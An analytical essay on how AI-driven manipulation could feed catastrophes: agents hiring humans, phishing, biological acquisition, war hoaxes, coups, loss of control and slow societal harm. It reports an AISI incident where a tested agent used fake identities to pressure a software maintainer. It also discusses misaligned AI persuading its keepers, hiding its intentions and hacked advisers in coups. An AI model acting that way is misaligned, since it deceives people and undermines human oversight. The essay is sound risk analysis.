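In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents advertise jobs for people. One agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from the first two weeks. At least 99 came through channels built for software, although a person may have been behind some of them. The median pay was $25.

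Most of the jobs were harmless, but some involved opening accounts in bulk or impersonating someone in job interviews. The site labelled 300 of the 303 employers as human, including all that used the software channels, so workers could not reliably tell whether they were working for a machine.

The market is much smaller than its publicity suggests. RentAHuman claims more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). But YeckehZaare's *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) found only 779 genuine task listings there on 31 May, and employers had already cancelled more than half. The site or its users had labelled 72 as coming from an agent or bot. Almost half of the tasks involved physical action. Two rival sites were nearly empty, and still were in August. A reporter who spent two days looking for work on RentAHuman earned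 nothing, according to the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

An AI agent can use these sites to advertise for, instruct and pay a person without a human intermediary. The sites are poor evidence that agents can recruit people for crimes, since most advertisers failed to fill even legal jobs. Employers had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, though many of these employers may never have meant to pay anyone.

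AI systems have also tried to deceive outsiders into helping them, without being told to. The *Incident Report* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026 describes an agent AISI was testing that used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately removed some safeguards for the test, and it does not yet know how far the agent understood that its actions were real. The incident shows that an agent may try this, but it is little guide to how often agents would do so in ordinary use or how often people would give in.

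### What AI would change

The argument that AI would make recruitment cheaper is weakest when the recruit acts for money. Suppose a human recruiter earns $20 an hour and spends ten hours on each recruit (both figures are invented). The recruiter is paid $200 per recruit, while the arsonist is paid $1,500 to $3,000, so replacing the recruiter with an AI system would save only 6–12% of the total. The saving would be a larger share for recruits who work for a few hundred euros, as most of those who travelled to another country for an attack did.

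Deception and conversion are different, because most of the work is conversation. A courier who thinks he is delivering spare parts charges only the normal fee, and a convert may charge nothing. AI would therefore help most with the methods that can involve manipulation. However, few people who come to approve of violence ever act on it, which limits what conversion can achieve, however much is spent on it.

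The better argument is that AI could recruit people on a larger scale. A dance teacher in Russia recruited at least a dozen saboteurs for attacks in four EU countries in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*. An AI system could hold thousands of recruiting conversations at once, in any major language, and spend months on a person who hesitated. It could also replace the local intermediaries who pass on tasks for Russian officers and who might be arrested or reveal what they know. But recruitment advertisements already reach enormous numbers of people, so the shortage may be of people willing to do the work. A system that answered everyone would also talk to more undercover police officers and more reporters like those from Vot Tak.

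Krook points out that a criminal organiser can split a plan so that each person knows only his own part. One worker photographs a gate, another rents a van and a third collects a parcel, and none of them has to think about a crime. Human handlers already divide work this way. *Russia's low-level agents*, a study of 145 recruits, found hierarchical networks divided into separate compartments. An AI system could keep track of far more pieces. Splitting a plan also makes it harder to catch recruitment by screening job listings. Seven simple screening rules written by Mehta and Deshkumar flagged 51 abusive listings and only one harmless one, but such rules depend on suspicious wording, and a request to photograph a gate need not contain any.

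Unreliable recruits seriously limit what attackers can do. In September 2024, Russian military intelligence sent two men from Spain to burn military equipment in Lithuania, but they failed to set it alight. Poland's security service says that Russia has since moved towards organised crime networks and people with military or police experience, which suggests that it had more trouble finding competent recruits than finding recruits at all. The IISS still counts unskilled people recruited online as by far the largest group, so the change is partial. AI could find more such people, but that alone would not make them competent.

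Four years of this state-funded recruitment have caused fires and explosions but apparently little or no loss of life. Henry Wilkinson, Dragonfly's chief intelligence officer, told Newsweek that a death would be a significant escalation. The IISS concluded that the campaign had not reduced European support for Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals*. This counts against the idea that cheap recruits are enough to cause a catastrophe.

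Russia's sabotage campaign is weaker evidence about what recruits could do for someone who wanted mass casualties. Intelligence officials quoted in UNN's *Russia has launched a new campaign of sabotage against defense plants* think Russia plans its attacks to stay below the level that would trigger NATO's mutual defence clause. The low death toll may therefore reflect Russia's restraint as much as the limits of its recruits. The IISS warns that a mass-casualty incident is possible.

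### How many recruits can keep a secret

The more people know about a secret plan, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose each recruit independently has a 5% chance of reporting the plan to someone who can stop it. With ten recruits, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). With fifty, it is 92%. An AI system therefore gains little from being able to recruit thousands of people if they know about the plan and it has to stay secret.

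Deceiving recruits lowers the chance of exposure, because people cannot report a plan they do not suspect. If forty of the fifty suspect nothing, only ten might report it, and the chance of exposure falls back to 40%. If none of the fifty suspects anything, the chance that a recruit will expose the plan is zero.

But some deceived people find out, and they have more reason to go to the police than someone who knew all along. A hired arsonist who reports the plan has to admit his own part in it, while a courier who discovers a bomb in what he thought was a box of spare parts has nothing to confess. Suppose that one deceived recruit in ten finds out and half of those report it. Each recruit then has a 5% chance of exposing the plan, the same as if the attacker had told them everything. At that reporting rate, deception protects the plan only if fewer than one in ten find out.

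| Deceived recruits who find out (half of them report it) | Chance that any one recruit reports | Exposure with 10 recruits | With 50 | With 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 | 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost certain |
| One in 50 | 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| One in 500 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The Russian cases suggest that it is difficult to keep recruits uninformed. About 90% of the people in the ICCT data acted with at least one other person, and people who work together can compare what they were told. An AI operator could avoid this by hiring strangers separately, as RentAHuman allows. According to the study of 145 recruits, Russian officers' careless security makes it hard for Moscow to claim ignorance, and an AI operator might make fewer such mistakes. But if it ran on a company's servers, one recruit's report could still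 expose the others.

Leaks do little to stop a long series of small attacks. When the police arrest one arsonist, the organisers lose one attack, and the next recruit may know nothing about him. The officers in charge stay in Russia, out of reach. But leaks are a real obstacle to one large attack that needs many people to keep quiet until the day it happens.

Splitting up the work cannot hide the crime from everyone involved, either. A recruit might think photographing a gate is an ordinary errand but would not think that about setting fire to a building, so at least a few people must usually know they are committing a crime. If ten people know and forty do not, the exposure risk is closer to that of a group of ten than a group of fifty. The harm ten willing people can do depends on which weapons, computer systems or public offices they can access.

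## Manipulation as one step in another catastrophe

On the enabling route, manipulation helps bring about a bombing, a cyberattack or a war, which then causes the deaths. For example, a courier might unknowingly deliver a bomb for someone else. On the standalone route, the people whose minds were changed do the killing themselves, as many did in Rwanda.

When manipulation is one step in a larger plan, its importance depends on how much the deception raises the chance that the whole plan works. Average effects on opinion are weak evidence of that.

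### Bottlenecks

Suppose a plan works only if four independent steps all succeed. Three steps each have a 50% chance of success, and the fourth, which requires deceiving someone, has a 20% chance. The plan then has a 2.5% chance of success (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2). An AI system that raised the chance of deceiving that person to 60% would triple the plan's chance of success to 7.5%.

If the attacker could already deceive the person 90% of the time, the plan would succeed about 11% of the time, and a perfect manipulator would raise that only to 12.5%. So the same technology can matter a great deal in one plan and hardly at all in another. Perfecting a step can multiply a plan's chances by at most 1 divided by the step's current chance of success, which is 5 for a step that succeeds 20% of the time and about 1.1 for a step that succeeds 90% of the time.

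Attackers may have a second way to get the same result. Suppose a hacker can enter a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and each works 20% of the time. If he tries both, he gets in 36% of the time. If AI triples his chance of tricking someone, he gets in 68% of the time. But if AI has already raised his chance of finding a flaw to 90%, the same improvement in trickery raises his overall chance only from 92% to 96%.

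### Cyberattacks

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, and spear phishing tailors the email to the recipient. Researchers have measured phishing better than any other step on the enabling route. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested emails on 101 people recruited mainly through universities. The study's AI tool searched the web for each person's work and interests, then wrote and sent an email based on what it found.

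| Email | Tailoring | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | Mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| Written by AI | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | A separate email for each person | 56% |

AI matched the experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 70%. The participants had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click. On the other hand, 41 of the 101 neither clicked nor claimed their gift card within a week, and some may never have read the email.

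The larger difference was in cost. The researchers spent about 34 minutes per person doing the AI's work by hand for four people, while the AI did it for roughly four cents an email. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 7,700 people, starting with only their email addresses. Phishing Tackle, a company that sells security training, reports that the personalised emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each.

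How much this helps an attacker depends on whom he needs to reach. If he writes to 50 employees and each has a 12% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 99.8%, assuming their choices are independent. Ordinary spam is enough, provided it gets through the filters. If he needs one particular system administrator, raising the chance from 12% to 54% is a large gain. But an attacker with a single important target can spend half an hour writing the email himself, and the experts in the experiment matched the AI with one email that they had not tailored to each recipient. AI most helps an attacker who wants to deceive particular people in hundreds of organisations at once.

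Clicking a phishing link also doesn't always lead to a breach, or a breach to a catastrophe. In 2015, hackers used phishing emails to get into Ukrainian electricity companies. Getting in was the easier part, and they then spent months inside the networks before they cut power to about 225,000 customers. The power was back within hours. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where some of Czybik's team work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts. It recommends limiting what an intruder can do next, which works however convincing the emails become.

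AI can also help defenders. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 381 emails, and it flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 genuine ones. Eighteen genuine emails are too few to show that the filter would be usable, because the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%. An office would probably switch off a filter that blocked even one genuine email in 50.

Phishing therefore seems to be a bottleneck for few of the attacks that could cause severe harm. It would be even less of a bottleneck if a model could find and exploit software flaws without help, which is roughly how OpenAI defines its Critical level for cyber capability.

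### Biological attacks

OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Manipulation is most relevant to acquisition, because suppliers, laboratory managers and safety officers decide who gets dangerous material. An attacker might deceive one of them about who he is or why he wants the material.

People have obtained dangerous microbes by deception without AI. In 1995, an American named Larry Wayne Harris obtained plague bacteria by post after misrepresenting himself to the supplier. The supplier later became suspicious, and the authorities recovered the vials. Congress then passed a law that led to tighter controls on who may receive such microbes. Rules like these make lying less effective, because an employee who may send material only to registered laboratories has less to decide. Deception can still work,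 though, since someone has to check that a request really comes from the laboratory it names.

Apparently nobody has published an experiment on how often AI could deceive these gatekeepers. The phishing results are a poor substitute, because a student who clicks on a link about a research job risks little and decides in seconds, while a supplier can take a week and call the laboratory.

Access has not been the only obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo nerve gas attack, sprayed anthrax from a building in the city in 1993 and is not known to have killed anyone. It had grown a harmless vaccine strain, and its spraying equipment worked badly. The sect had already persuaded trained scientists to join, so the attack did not fail for lack of persuasion.

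This could change if AI made the technical steps easier. If the other three steps in the four-step example each had a 0.9 chance of success instead of 0.5, raising the chance of successful deception from 0.2 to 0.6 would still triple the plan's chance of success. But that chance would now rise from about 15% to 44%, a gain of 29 percentage points instead of five. As models get better at the science, preventing an attack depends more on the people who control access. A model that let an attacker do without those people would make manipulation matter less, and developers already test for biological capabilities of that kind.

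### War

In an international crisis, manipulation could mislead a leader about what an opponent has done or is about to do. In December 2016, a fake news story claimed that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too", according to The Express Tribune's *Khawaja Asif directs nuclear threat at Israel after reading fake news* (2016). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) uses the incident to show that false information can mislead national decision-makers as well as the public.

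The fake was crude, but it fooled Asif. It attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had already left office, and Israel's defence ministry publicly denied it on 24 December, as TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news* describes. A better forgery might fool more ministers. The incident stayed harmless because Asif responded with a tweet rather than an order, the two countries were not in a military confrontation, and Israel had time to reply.

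A more dangerous case came in November 2008, during the attack on Mumbai by gunmen from Pakistan. A caller posing as India's foreign minister reached Pakistan's president through a channel that leaders use for serious business and threatened war. Pakistani newspapers reported that the air force went on high alert for about a day. The caller used an ordinary human voice. AI that can imitate a particular minister would let more people attempt such a call, and would fool a listener who relied on recognising the speaker. An official could still detect the hoax by hanging up and ringing the ministry back.

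Governments that already want a war are easy to mislead, but deceiving them may change little. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. US Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim to the UN Security Council six weeks before the invasion of Iraq, even though some intelligence officials doubted Curveball. The Bush administration had several other reasons for invading and would probably have gone ahead without his story.

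Deception is most likely to tip leaders into nuclear war when they are undecided, have minutes to choose and cannot check what they hear. Such moments are rare, so an attacker would have few chances. It is also hard to say who would want to start a nuclear war, since they might not survive it. A terrorist group or a third country could judge that risk differently.

### Seizing power

Most people who seize a country need others to help them or stand aside. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that future AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey only him. Executives at an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to them and that the army later uses. A few insiders could keep the most powerful systems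 for themselves.

This argument counts against treating persuasion as the main danger. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, and officials can resign or tell the press. A leader with a robot army would not have to win any of these people over, so even perfect manipulation would add little to his chances of seizing power.

Until armies reach that point, the main obstacle to a coup may well be getting other people to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some by tiny forces. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A group that small can succeed only if the rest of the army stays out of it, and plotters often achieve this by making their victory look inevitable. An officer who thinks the coup has already succeeded has little reason to risk his life opposing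 it, whatever he thinks of the plotters.

In one of the paper's imagined scenarios, most military staff rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it so that it tells everyone at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already complete. Each officer only has to believe one false report from a source that has been reliable until then. His political views, which would be hard to change, can stay the same. If he asks a colleague, the colleague has heard the same thing, which looks like independent confirmation.

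That scenario is an illustration, not evidence that the plan would work. Officers could still check what they were told by calling a base commander or looking outside. The plan also depends on the army using a single adviser. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers, though their aim is to guard against secret loyalties.

Persuasion plays a larger part in another of their scenarios. A president with sole access to a superhuman AI workforce wins landslide elections through perfectly targeted messages, then uses a staged emergency to dissolve the legislature. Evidence from real campaigns gives little reason to expect landslides from better messages alone, but it comes from contests in which both sides could campaign. This president would face no comparable rival and could also use the courts, the police and the emergency.

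Leaders might even have to persuade AI systems. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a commander could search for legal arguments that lead military AI systems to accept an unlawful order. Experiments on human volunteers would not show whether such arguments work on AI.

### AI systems that escape control

Manipulation also appears in arguments about AI systems that pursue their own goals and resist correction. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among six abilities that could help such a system gain power. The others were hacking, strategic planning, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. He gave the example of a confined system persuading its keepers to release it.

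A system that can only talk has to persuade people in order to act. But developers now routinely let AI agents run code, browse the internet and send messages, so an agent may not need to persuade anyone to give it access to the outside world. It would still need people for some physical tasks, at least until robots could do them, but hiring people might be easier than winning them over to its cause. As for misleading the people who oversee it, Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers could already train models to hide their intentions, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover.

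Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, described a slower process in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), which he labelled speculation. He expected AI to make propaganda gradually more effective while defences also improved, leaving societies moderately worse at reasoning together. He worried that this would make them worse at noticing and solving AI safety problems, so that they might lose the chance to prevent a takeover long before one happened. In this scenario, manipulation weakens the people who would stop the AI system, which makes each step of its plan more likely to succeed, but manipulation is not itself a step in the plan.

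The size of that effect is very uncertain. The experiments and election studies since 2020 give some support to his expectation of gradual change, but they do not measure how well a society handles a technical danger. Far more AI companies, governments and journalists discuss AI risk now than in 2020, so any decline in public reasoning has not stopped the subject from getting attention.

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, argued in 2021 that persuasive AI might arrive years before AI that could carry out long plans. A developer can train a system to persuade using feedback from conversations that last minutes, but feedback on a plan that runs for months comes slowly. In the meantime, persuasion could be dangerous on its own. Barnes thought that once systems could plan as well as a skilled strategist, manipulation would be only one of the tools they used to gain power.

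Other writers have argued that a system would not need exceptional eloquence. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have good reason to trust a system that is usually right, and so may not notice when one piece of its advice is wrong. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that a modest advantage in persuasion could be enough if the target is the head of an AI company.

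The point about trust is the stronger of the two, because people already tend to stop checking an assistant that has usually been right. The head of a company would be a valuable target, but the board, security team and competitors would question a strange decision. An AI system that advised all of them would be harder to resist, for the same reason that the hacked military adviser would be.

### Where to count the risk

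If manipulation helps a hacker shut down a power grid, anyone who keeps a list of AI dangers could count the resulting deaths under cyberattack or under manipulation. The choice affects which team tests for the danger and whether a model crosses a threshold.

OpenAI says it handles persuasion outside its *Preparedness Framework*, but several parts of the framework cover manipulation under other names. A model reaches the High level for cyber capability if it removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Such an operation may well include phishing. The company's biological tests cover the acquisition stage. "Undermining Safeguards", one of the areas it researches without setting thresholds, includes deception by the model.

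Counting manipulation as one step in another catastrophe avoids counting the same deaths twice and directs attention to whether the whole plan would work. It can also reveal combined effects that separate tests of deception and technical ability would miss. In the four-step example, raising the chance that the deception succeeds from 0.2 to 0.6 adds five percentage points to the plan's chance of success. Making one of the other steps certain, with deception still at 0.2, adds 2.5 points. A model that does both raises the plan's chance from 2.5% to 15%, a gain of 12.5 points, which is five more than the two separate gains combined.

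The main drawback of counting manipulation within each kind of catastrophe is that each team sees only its own share of the effect. As an invented example, suppose there are five kinds of catastrophe, each with a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and better manipulation raises each chance to 1.2%. Each team sees an increase of 0.2 percentage points and might reasonably ignore it, but together the increases add one point, as much as a sixth kind of catastrophe would. Someone who tracked manipulation separately would notice the total. If they then added that 1% to the five risks of 1.2%, however, they would count it twice and get 7% instead of 6%.

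Barnes's rough estimates show how much the risk from persuasion can depend on how it is counted. She guessed that persuasion, considered separately, was about a tenth as large a risk as misaligned AI. She also guessed that society-wide persuasion would play a significant part in about a quarter of the catastrophes that misaligned AI might cause. If, for illustration, misaligned AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from persuasion would be 1% by the first method and 2.5% by the second. She described her estimates as uncertain and the two categories as overlapping.

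The evidence so far suggests that an AI system good at one kind of manipulation is not necessarily good at others, which weakens the case for tracking manipulation separately. In the Google DeepMind experiments, success in finance did not predict success in health or public policy, even though all of the experiments involved conversations with volunteers about their own choices. Getting a student to click on a link, a supplier to release a microbe and an officer to stay in his barracks are much less alike. A single manipulation score could therefore give false reassurance about a plan that the test did not cover.

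A sensible compromise is to test deception separately for each kind of plan, count any deaths under the catastrophe that causes them, and make one person responsible for adding up what manipulation contributes across all the catastrophes. This would cover manipulation that enables another catastrophe, but not a massacre by people whom an AI system had persuaded to kill with weapons they already owned, because no other domain on the list would count those deaths.

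## Slow harm and harm that cannot be undone

The last premise of the argument for catastrophe is that nobody can stop or undo the harm in time. This matters most when manipulation does harm gradually rather than in a single disaster. Even many small harms may not add up to a large one if false beliefs fade and countries recover, but they accumulate if they last.

### When small harms add up

Concentrated harm can have a limit. A criminal who empties one family's savings account, for example, can take no more than was in it. Diffuse harm may have no such limit, and how large it grows depends partly on how quickly each injury goes away.

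Suppose that each month an assistant convinces 1,000 more people that vaccines are poisonous, and a fixed share of all believers give up the belief (the figures are invented).

| Believers who give up the belief each month | Believers after one year | After ten years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,700 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2% | 10,800 | 45,600 | 50,000 |
| None | 12,000 | 120,000 | None, until the assistant runs out of people |

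The maximum number of believers is the number who join each month divided by the share who leave each month. If 1,000 people join and 20% of believers leave each month, the total stops growing at 5,000, because 1,000 people then leave as 1,000 join.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares slow AI risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but add up to serious damage. Methane breaks down in about 12 years, so its level stops rising if emissions stay constant, but much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries. In experiments, the changes chatbots made to people's opinions faded, more like methane, but what people do while they hold a belief can have permanent effects. Researchers estimated that more than 200,000 American adults who died of Covid between mid-2021 and late 2022 would have lived if they had been vaccinated. Nobody knows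 how many of them refused vaccination because of falsehoods, but the deaths, though separate and spread over more than a year, together far exceed the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system seizes control. An accumulative one comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken societies until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

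She illustrates the second with an imagined 2040 in which forgeries and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because years of manipulation have left the public distrustful and divided, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

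This shows how manipulation could make another disaster worse, but not by how much. A blackout across three continents would be a catastrophe even in a trusting society. Kasirzadeh also does not say where the critical thresholds lie. She reasonably answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by calling for monitoring and simulation. But until someone sets a threshold, the theory cannot be refuted, and only a collapse could confirm it.

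*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the old limits on harm might not hold. Until now, an ideology has needed people to believe it and pass it on, so one that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. The Peoples Temple, for example, ended soon after the deaths at Jonestown. If AI systems wrote an ideology's texts, spread them and recruited for it, the ideology could survive the loss of its followers and find new ones. AI could also try out new versions of a harmful message faster than societies develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies", such as the habit of ignoring spam.

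Ideologies led people to commit genocide even under the old limit, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. Their argument therefore matters more for whether humanity could recover than for whether thousands of people might die. An ideology sustained only by software would hurt nobody until people acted on it or AI systems had power of their own. They expect AI systems to gain that power as companies and governments use them to replace workers, officials and soldiers, and their argument depends more on this replacement than on persuasion.

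Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe societies sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He argues that they include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process, such as protest, regulation or people rejecting the technology. This is slightly unfair. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss remedies that could backfire, such as letting the state police AI-generated culture and so giving it more power over what citizens believe. But neither paper estimates how strong the resistance would be, and the conclusion depends on that. Jedlička doesn't think resistance guarantees safety either, since he expects that it could bring serious social conflict.

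### Making true evidence deniable

Manipulation can also do slow damage by making people doubt things that are true. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called one form of this the "liar's dividend". Once people know that software can forge a video, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery. This gets easier as the public learns more about forgeries, so teaching people to be suspicious, an obvious defence against deepfakes, also helps liars.

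Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) write in *The Liar's Dividend* that a claim that a video showing Gabon's president in good health was a deepfake helped prompt a failed military coup. They tested the effect of such claims in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals through text or video, and some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or a deepfake.

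When participants read about the scandal in text, these statements raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that opposition to the politician fell by 10 to 12 percentage points, to around 32–34%. When participants saw a video, the statements mostly made no detectable difference. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

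The result for video is reassuring but may not last. Schiff and colleagues published their findings in February 2024, and video generators have improved a great deal since. Their most recent experiment also suggested that false claims of deepfakes might work better as people become more aware of the technology.

There is less evidence that AI content is destroying trust in general. The false claims in these experiments did not reduce general trust in the media. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), a review of research, warns that exposure to manipulated media can make audiences doubt genuine journalism, but recent experiments give a more mixed picture:

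- *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) reports a survey in which people generally trusted AI-written articles as much as human-written ones, and sometimes trusted them more when the text contained toxic language. This measured trust in the articles, so it shows that AI can write believable disinformation but not what reading it does to trust afterwards.
- Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, varied how much 40 readers were told about AI's role in political and lifestyle news. Not every disclosure lowered trust, though a sample of 40 could easily miss a modest effect.
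- In a 2025 field experiment, Filipe Campante and colleagues showed some readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Those readers trusted news less, including the newspaper's own, but visited its website about 2.5% more often in the following days.
- Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at AISI ran experiments in 2025 with 2,858 people in Britain. Asking a chatbot about political issues improved their knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

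The German result suggests that worried readers may look harder for a source they can rely on, which is one way societies adapt. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test for a decline over ten years, and the British volunteers used chatbots that nobody had set up to mislead them.

### Whether persuaded people would accept a correction

Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that OpenAI's rule that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy makes some sense, because a harm that people can deal with after it starts is less urgent. But he objects that persuasion could prevent people from dealing with it, because "you (and others) would be persuaded not to". A sufficiently persuasive system could convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not persuasive.

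A dictatorship that relies on propaganda may not fit this description, because its subjects may want change but be unable to organise it. Most East Germans could watch West German television, and by the 1980s many did not believe what their own government told them. Schiff and colleagues note that authoritarian governments also use false information to signal their power and to make people display loyalty, which works whether or not anyone believes it. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig and the security forces did not shoot. People could then see how many others were willing to march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

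North Korea has kept foreign media out much more effectively. Its government has lasted since 1948, through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. So a dictatorship may be reversible in principle and still outlast most of the people who live under it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services. If AI replaced those people, no human would be there to hold fire on a crowd like the one in Leipzig. The premise that harm cannot be undone is strongest in this case, though the case depends at least as much on force as on persuasion.

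In a romance fraud, the victim may resist correction. Suppose a widow believes she is engaged to an engineer she met online. He has told her that banks invent excuses to stop customers from moving their money, so when her bank warns her, she lies about the payment. His lies keep her from accepting correction for as long as the fraud lasts. It typically ends when her money runs out and the engineer disappears. She then wants the harm undone, and other people can undo part of it. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to refund victims of such payments up to £85,000. AI could make the deception last longer, because a gang could keep sending her affectionate messages for years at little expense, and she might never report the crime.

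In 2016, Edgar Maddison Welch took a rifle to a Washington pizzeria to rescue children he believed were held there. He searched the building, found no captives and gave himself up. Days later he told The New York Times that "the intel on this wasn't 100 percent", though he did not reject the whole story. His case shows how a conspiracy belief can fail when the believer can check it himself. He fired his rifle but hit no one. If he had killed someone, changing his mind afterwards would not have undone the harm.

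Many conspiracy theories make no claim that a believer could check by searching a room. Conversations with a chatbot weakened such beliefs in experiments by Costello and colleagues, but the volunteers were willing to talk to it. Someone who thought the chatbot was part of the plot might not have been. Mowshowitz's argument is about people like that, and the experiments provide little evidence about them.

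In these cases, people changed course when they encountered evidence the persuader did not control, such as an empty building, a fiancé who never arrived or a crowd in the street. An assistant that supplied most of a person's information could explain away more of this evidence, but it could not easily hide a crowd outside the window. Mowshowitz's argument is therefore plausible for a system far more persuasive than today's, or one that a government could protect from competition, but weaker for an ordinary chatbot whose users also get information from relatives, banks and newspapers.

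Corrections also have to arrive before people act. Chesney and Citron call elections and similar moments "decisional chokepoints" because people make a choice within a short time and cannot easily reverse it. Before the 2017 French presidential runoff, hackers released documents stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, some of them altered. The attack failed partly because his team and the press had time to point out its flaws. If the hackers had released a convincing forgery as the polls opened, corrections might have come too late.

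### Telling slow catastrophe from social change

People's unwillingness to reverse a change cannot be what makes it catastrophic, because people who have been persuaded of something good do not want to reverse it either. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and in 2021, 94% did. That change was not a catastrophe, though few people want to reverse it.

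A better test, from Kasirzadeh's account, is whether a society is losing its capacity to correct itself. Americans who opposed interracial marriage could still publish their views, vote and go to court throughout those decades, but they lost the argument. A slow catastrophe would take these means away from people who might later turn out to be right. It would also have to lead to severe harm, since a society could get worse at correcting small mistakes without terrible consequences.

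Researchers could measure some of this by tracking how long it takes most people to learn that a widely believed claim is false, whether governments still lose elections, and whether courts can still establish that a recording is genuine. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely read or watched content comes from AI rather than humans. That would show how much of a country's culture AI produces, but not whether people can still catch the errors in it. Falling trust is also hard to interpret, because people should trust a source less if it has become less reliable. A more useful measure would be whether people still trust true reports more than false ones.

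None of these measures has an obvious danger level, but we can compare how long a correction takes with how long the harm takes. A week's delay in correcting a false claim may do little harm in a dispute over taxes, but a false report of a massacre can set off reprisals the same night.

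## How AI developers and the EU have classified manipulation risk

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a potential cause of catastrophe from December 2023 until April 2025. Much of the disagreement since then has been about whether a company can detect the danger by testing a model before release.

### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four risks to track: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. Shortly before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on Twitter that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

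OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is usually rare because it takes a lot of human effort, as a doorstep conversation or a polished podcast does, and that a model can produce any persuasion up to its own level of skill with almost no human effort. OpenAI therefore rated each model by the kind of human persuasion it could match.

| Level | The model persuades about as well as | OpenAI's reason for the level |
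|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would be like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nobody: it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

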